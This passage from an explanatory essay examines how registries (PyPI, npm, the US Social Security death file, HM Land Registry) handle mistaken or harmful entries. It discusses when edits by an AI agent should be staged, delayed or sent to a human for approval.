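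*PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed a stronger kind of marking called yanking, which PyPI, the main registry for Python, now offers. PyPI's *Yanking* explains that installers ignore a yanked release unless it is the only one that matches the exact version requested. New projects therefore avoid the release, while projects that already depend on that version keep working. The developer can also reverse the marking. Like soft deletion, yanking preserves the entry's contents, but it also protects the people who rely on the entry.

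PyPI also allowed developers to delete their packages, and *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) listed several deletions that broke other people's software. In July 2022, the developer of the atomicwrites package deleted it to remove its "critical" label, without realizing that this would also delete every earlier release. Woodruff and Challande proposed allowing deletion only in the first 72 hours, with an exception for test versions. They found that nine of the 13 package registries they compared already restricted deletion. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion showed that a PEP might not be the right way to change PyPI's policy.

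Registries can't easily measure how many people would miss a package. Woodruff and Challande object to npm's rule about dependent packages because anyone can block a deletion by publishing a package that depends on the target. In December 2023, a package called "everything" depended on every public package on npm. Download counts are also unreliable, since a package with few users may be critical to them, and OpenSSF's *Package deletion policies* points out that people can inflate the figures. An agent deciding whether to remove a registry entry will have the same difficulty, because registries seldom list everyone who uses an entry.

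Leaving entries available can also be dangerous. If a yanked release contains malware, projects that request that exact version will still install it. Woodruff and Challande's proposal therefore let PyPI's administrators delete anything at any time.

### Living people recorded as dead

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, keeps a central record of deaths. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that the agency recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of those records (0.22%, or about 34 a day) were wrong.

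The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) gives an invented example. Mary leaves the hospital, and an employee of the federal health insurance program misreads her discharge date as her date of death. The program sends the error to the Social Security Administration, which stops her benefits. Checking Mary's name and number against the agency's records doesn't reveal the mistake, because both are correct and only the reported death is false.

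The agency shares its death data with other government agencies, and banks, insurers and other businesses can buy a version that leaves out reports from the states. A person wrongly listed as dead may lose a bank account, be unable to borrow or find work, or wait longer for a tax refund. Federal agencies that pay benefits must confirm a death independently before they act on the state data. Businesses must buy regular updates, but the board found no civil or criminal penalties for those that don't, and old copies of the file still circulate with their errors.

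A person wrongly recorded as dead usually has to visit an office with proof of identity to correct the record. The Social Security Administration's *Use of Numident Death Data* warns staff that they must correct the death record and the payment record separately. The agency gives the person a letter to show to banks and others. It will notify an organization that used the wrong information only if the person signs a request. The person harmed by the error therefore has to do much of the work of finding out who acted on it.

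The inspector general's auditors checked a random sample of 175 corrections. In 78 cases, staff had not documented, as required, why they had recorded or removed the death. In two others, they had corrected the death record but not the payment record. Without the reasons, the agency can't identify the causes of its errors or easily deal with a later false report about the same person.

Officials have also deliberately used the death record to cut people off. In April 2025, the acting commissioner of the Social Security Administration (SSA) ordered staff to add 6,231 noncitizens to it, according to a letter from the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025). The Department of Homeland Security had reported that their temporary permission to stay in the country had ended. CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* described the effect as "a financial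 death", since banks may cut off anyone on the list. The SSA removed the entries in early June. An AI agent would have needed to check whether the people were dead, because a check for authorization would not have stopped an order from the head of the agency.

### When the law leaves an error in place

Correcting a land register can harm someone who relied on the mistake. Suppose a fraudster poses as Anna and uses a forged transfer to sell her house to Ben, who suspects nothing. HM Land Registry, the registry for England and Wales, records Ben as the owner, and he moves in. Either Anna or Ben will then lose their home, depending on whether the registry restores Anna's name.

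HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 39* explains how the law handles such conflicts. Rectification is the correction of a mistake in a way that harms a registered owner's title. Since Ben is living in the house, the registry can rectify the entry without his consent only if he contributed substantially to the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or if leaving it uncorrected would be unjust. Whoever loses can claim an indemnity, a payment for the loss, without proving that the registry was at fault. If Ben loses the house, the *Land Registration Act 2002* treats his loss as though the forged transfer had been genuine.

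The amount of compensation depends on who loses the house. Suppose it was worth £200,000 when the registry made the mistake and £300,000 when the mistake came to light. If Ben loses the house to Anna, he could receive up to £300,000. If he keeps it, Anna could receive up to £200,000 plus interest. Either of them may also have preferred the house to the money.

The registry normally notifies the people a correction would affect and gives them until noon on the 15th working day to respond. If someone raises an objection that isn't groundless, the registry can't make the correction until the parties agree or a tribunal decides. An agent that found the forgery and immediately wrote Anna's name back would bypass Ben's right to object. Restoring the earlier entry would be a new decision about who owns the house, even though the agent had a full record of that entry.

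Fraud seems rare enough for such a scheme to be affordable. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that the registry identified 86 fraudulent applications out of more than 4.4 million in 2024–25. It paid less than £400,000 on four fraud and forgery claims that year. These figures leave out undetected fraud and payments for other kinds of mistake.

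### Limits on agents and other programs

It is unclear how many official registries let AI agents make entries themselves. According to Property Industry Eye's *HM Land Registry reveals progress in speed and digital transformation*, HM Land Registry uses AI to compare the documents in an application, which leaves caseworkers more time for complex work. Comparing documents carries less risk than changing the register, since a caseworker can still catch an error before anyone relies on it.

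Package registries have clearer limits on any program that publishes code. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced a queue for new versions. A program can upload a version to the queue, but nobody can install it until a human maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Maintainers can also block that program from publishing directly. A coding agent with these limits could prepare a release but not make it public, provided it couldn't use a maintainer's login.

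The approval may still be careless. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature that lets a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one identity check. If some of them fail to publish, the registry doesn't reverse the others. Approving in bulk is convenient for a developer who has read all 100, but it could also make it easier to approve an agent's work without reading it.

Automatic checks add some protection. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans new packages before anyone can install them, which typically takes about five minutes. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a time limit on adding files to a release, which prevents an attacker with a stolen password or token from adding a malicious file to one that people have trusted for years.

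### Which edits should wait

An agent should stage an edit if others will act on it immediately and nobody can undo their actions. For example, an agent adding a new bank account number to the supplier database could enter it as "pending" and have the payment system hold payments to that supplier until a clerk confirms the number by calling a telephone number already on file.

When an edit would take something away from people, the agent should usually notify them first, in a way that reaches them, so that they can object. The maintainers of codecov, a Python package, deleted it in April 2023 after a long warning period, but many users hadn't noticed the warnings, which appeared in the logs of automated systems. In the forum discussion of *PEP 763*, one participant suggested a "pending deletion" status that installation programs could show as a warning. That would probably work better than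 an announcement on a website, though users could still miss the warning if it appeared only in a log.

Delaying an edit can be expensive. At the 2025 error rate, the Social Security Administration recorded about 447 correct deaths for each wrong one. If every person reported dead had been receiving $2,000 a month, waiting a month before stopping payments would have sent about $894,000 to dead people for each living person it protected. The agency might recover much of that money. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) also cites a Treasury estimate that access to the full death file helped prevent or recover $113.5 million in improper payments in one year.

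Delaying some uses of the entry would make more sense than delaying the entry itself. The agency could stop benefits promptly, since it can pay any missed benefits later, but withhold unconfirmed deaths from banks until it has proof. Thieves would have longer to use a dead person's identity, but fewer living people would lose their accounts. The death file already marks unproven reports, so the agency would know which entries to withhold.

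Some edits should not wait for a person's approval. DNS records change constantly as machines fail and traffic shifts, so requiring approval for each change would itself cause outages. The registry can instead enforce limits automatically, such as rejecting any change that would leave a major service without an address. AWS is adding a similar limit to its load balancers, which distribute requests among machines. During the outage, faulty health checks led them to remove working machines, so AWS will cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The supplier database could similarly block an agent from hiding more than a few active suppliers an hour.
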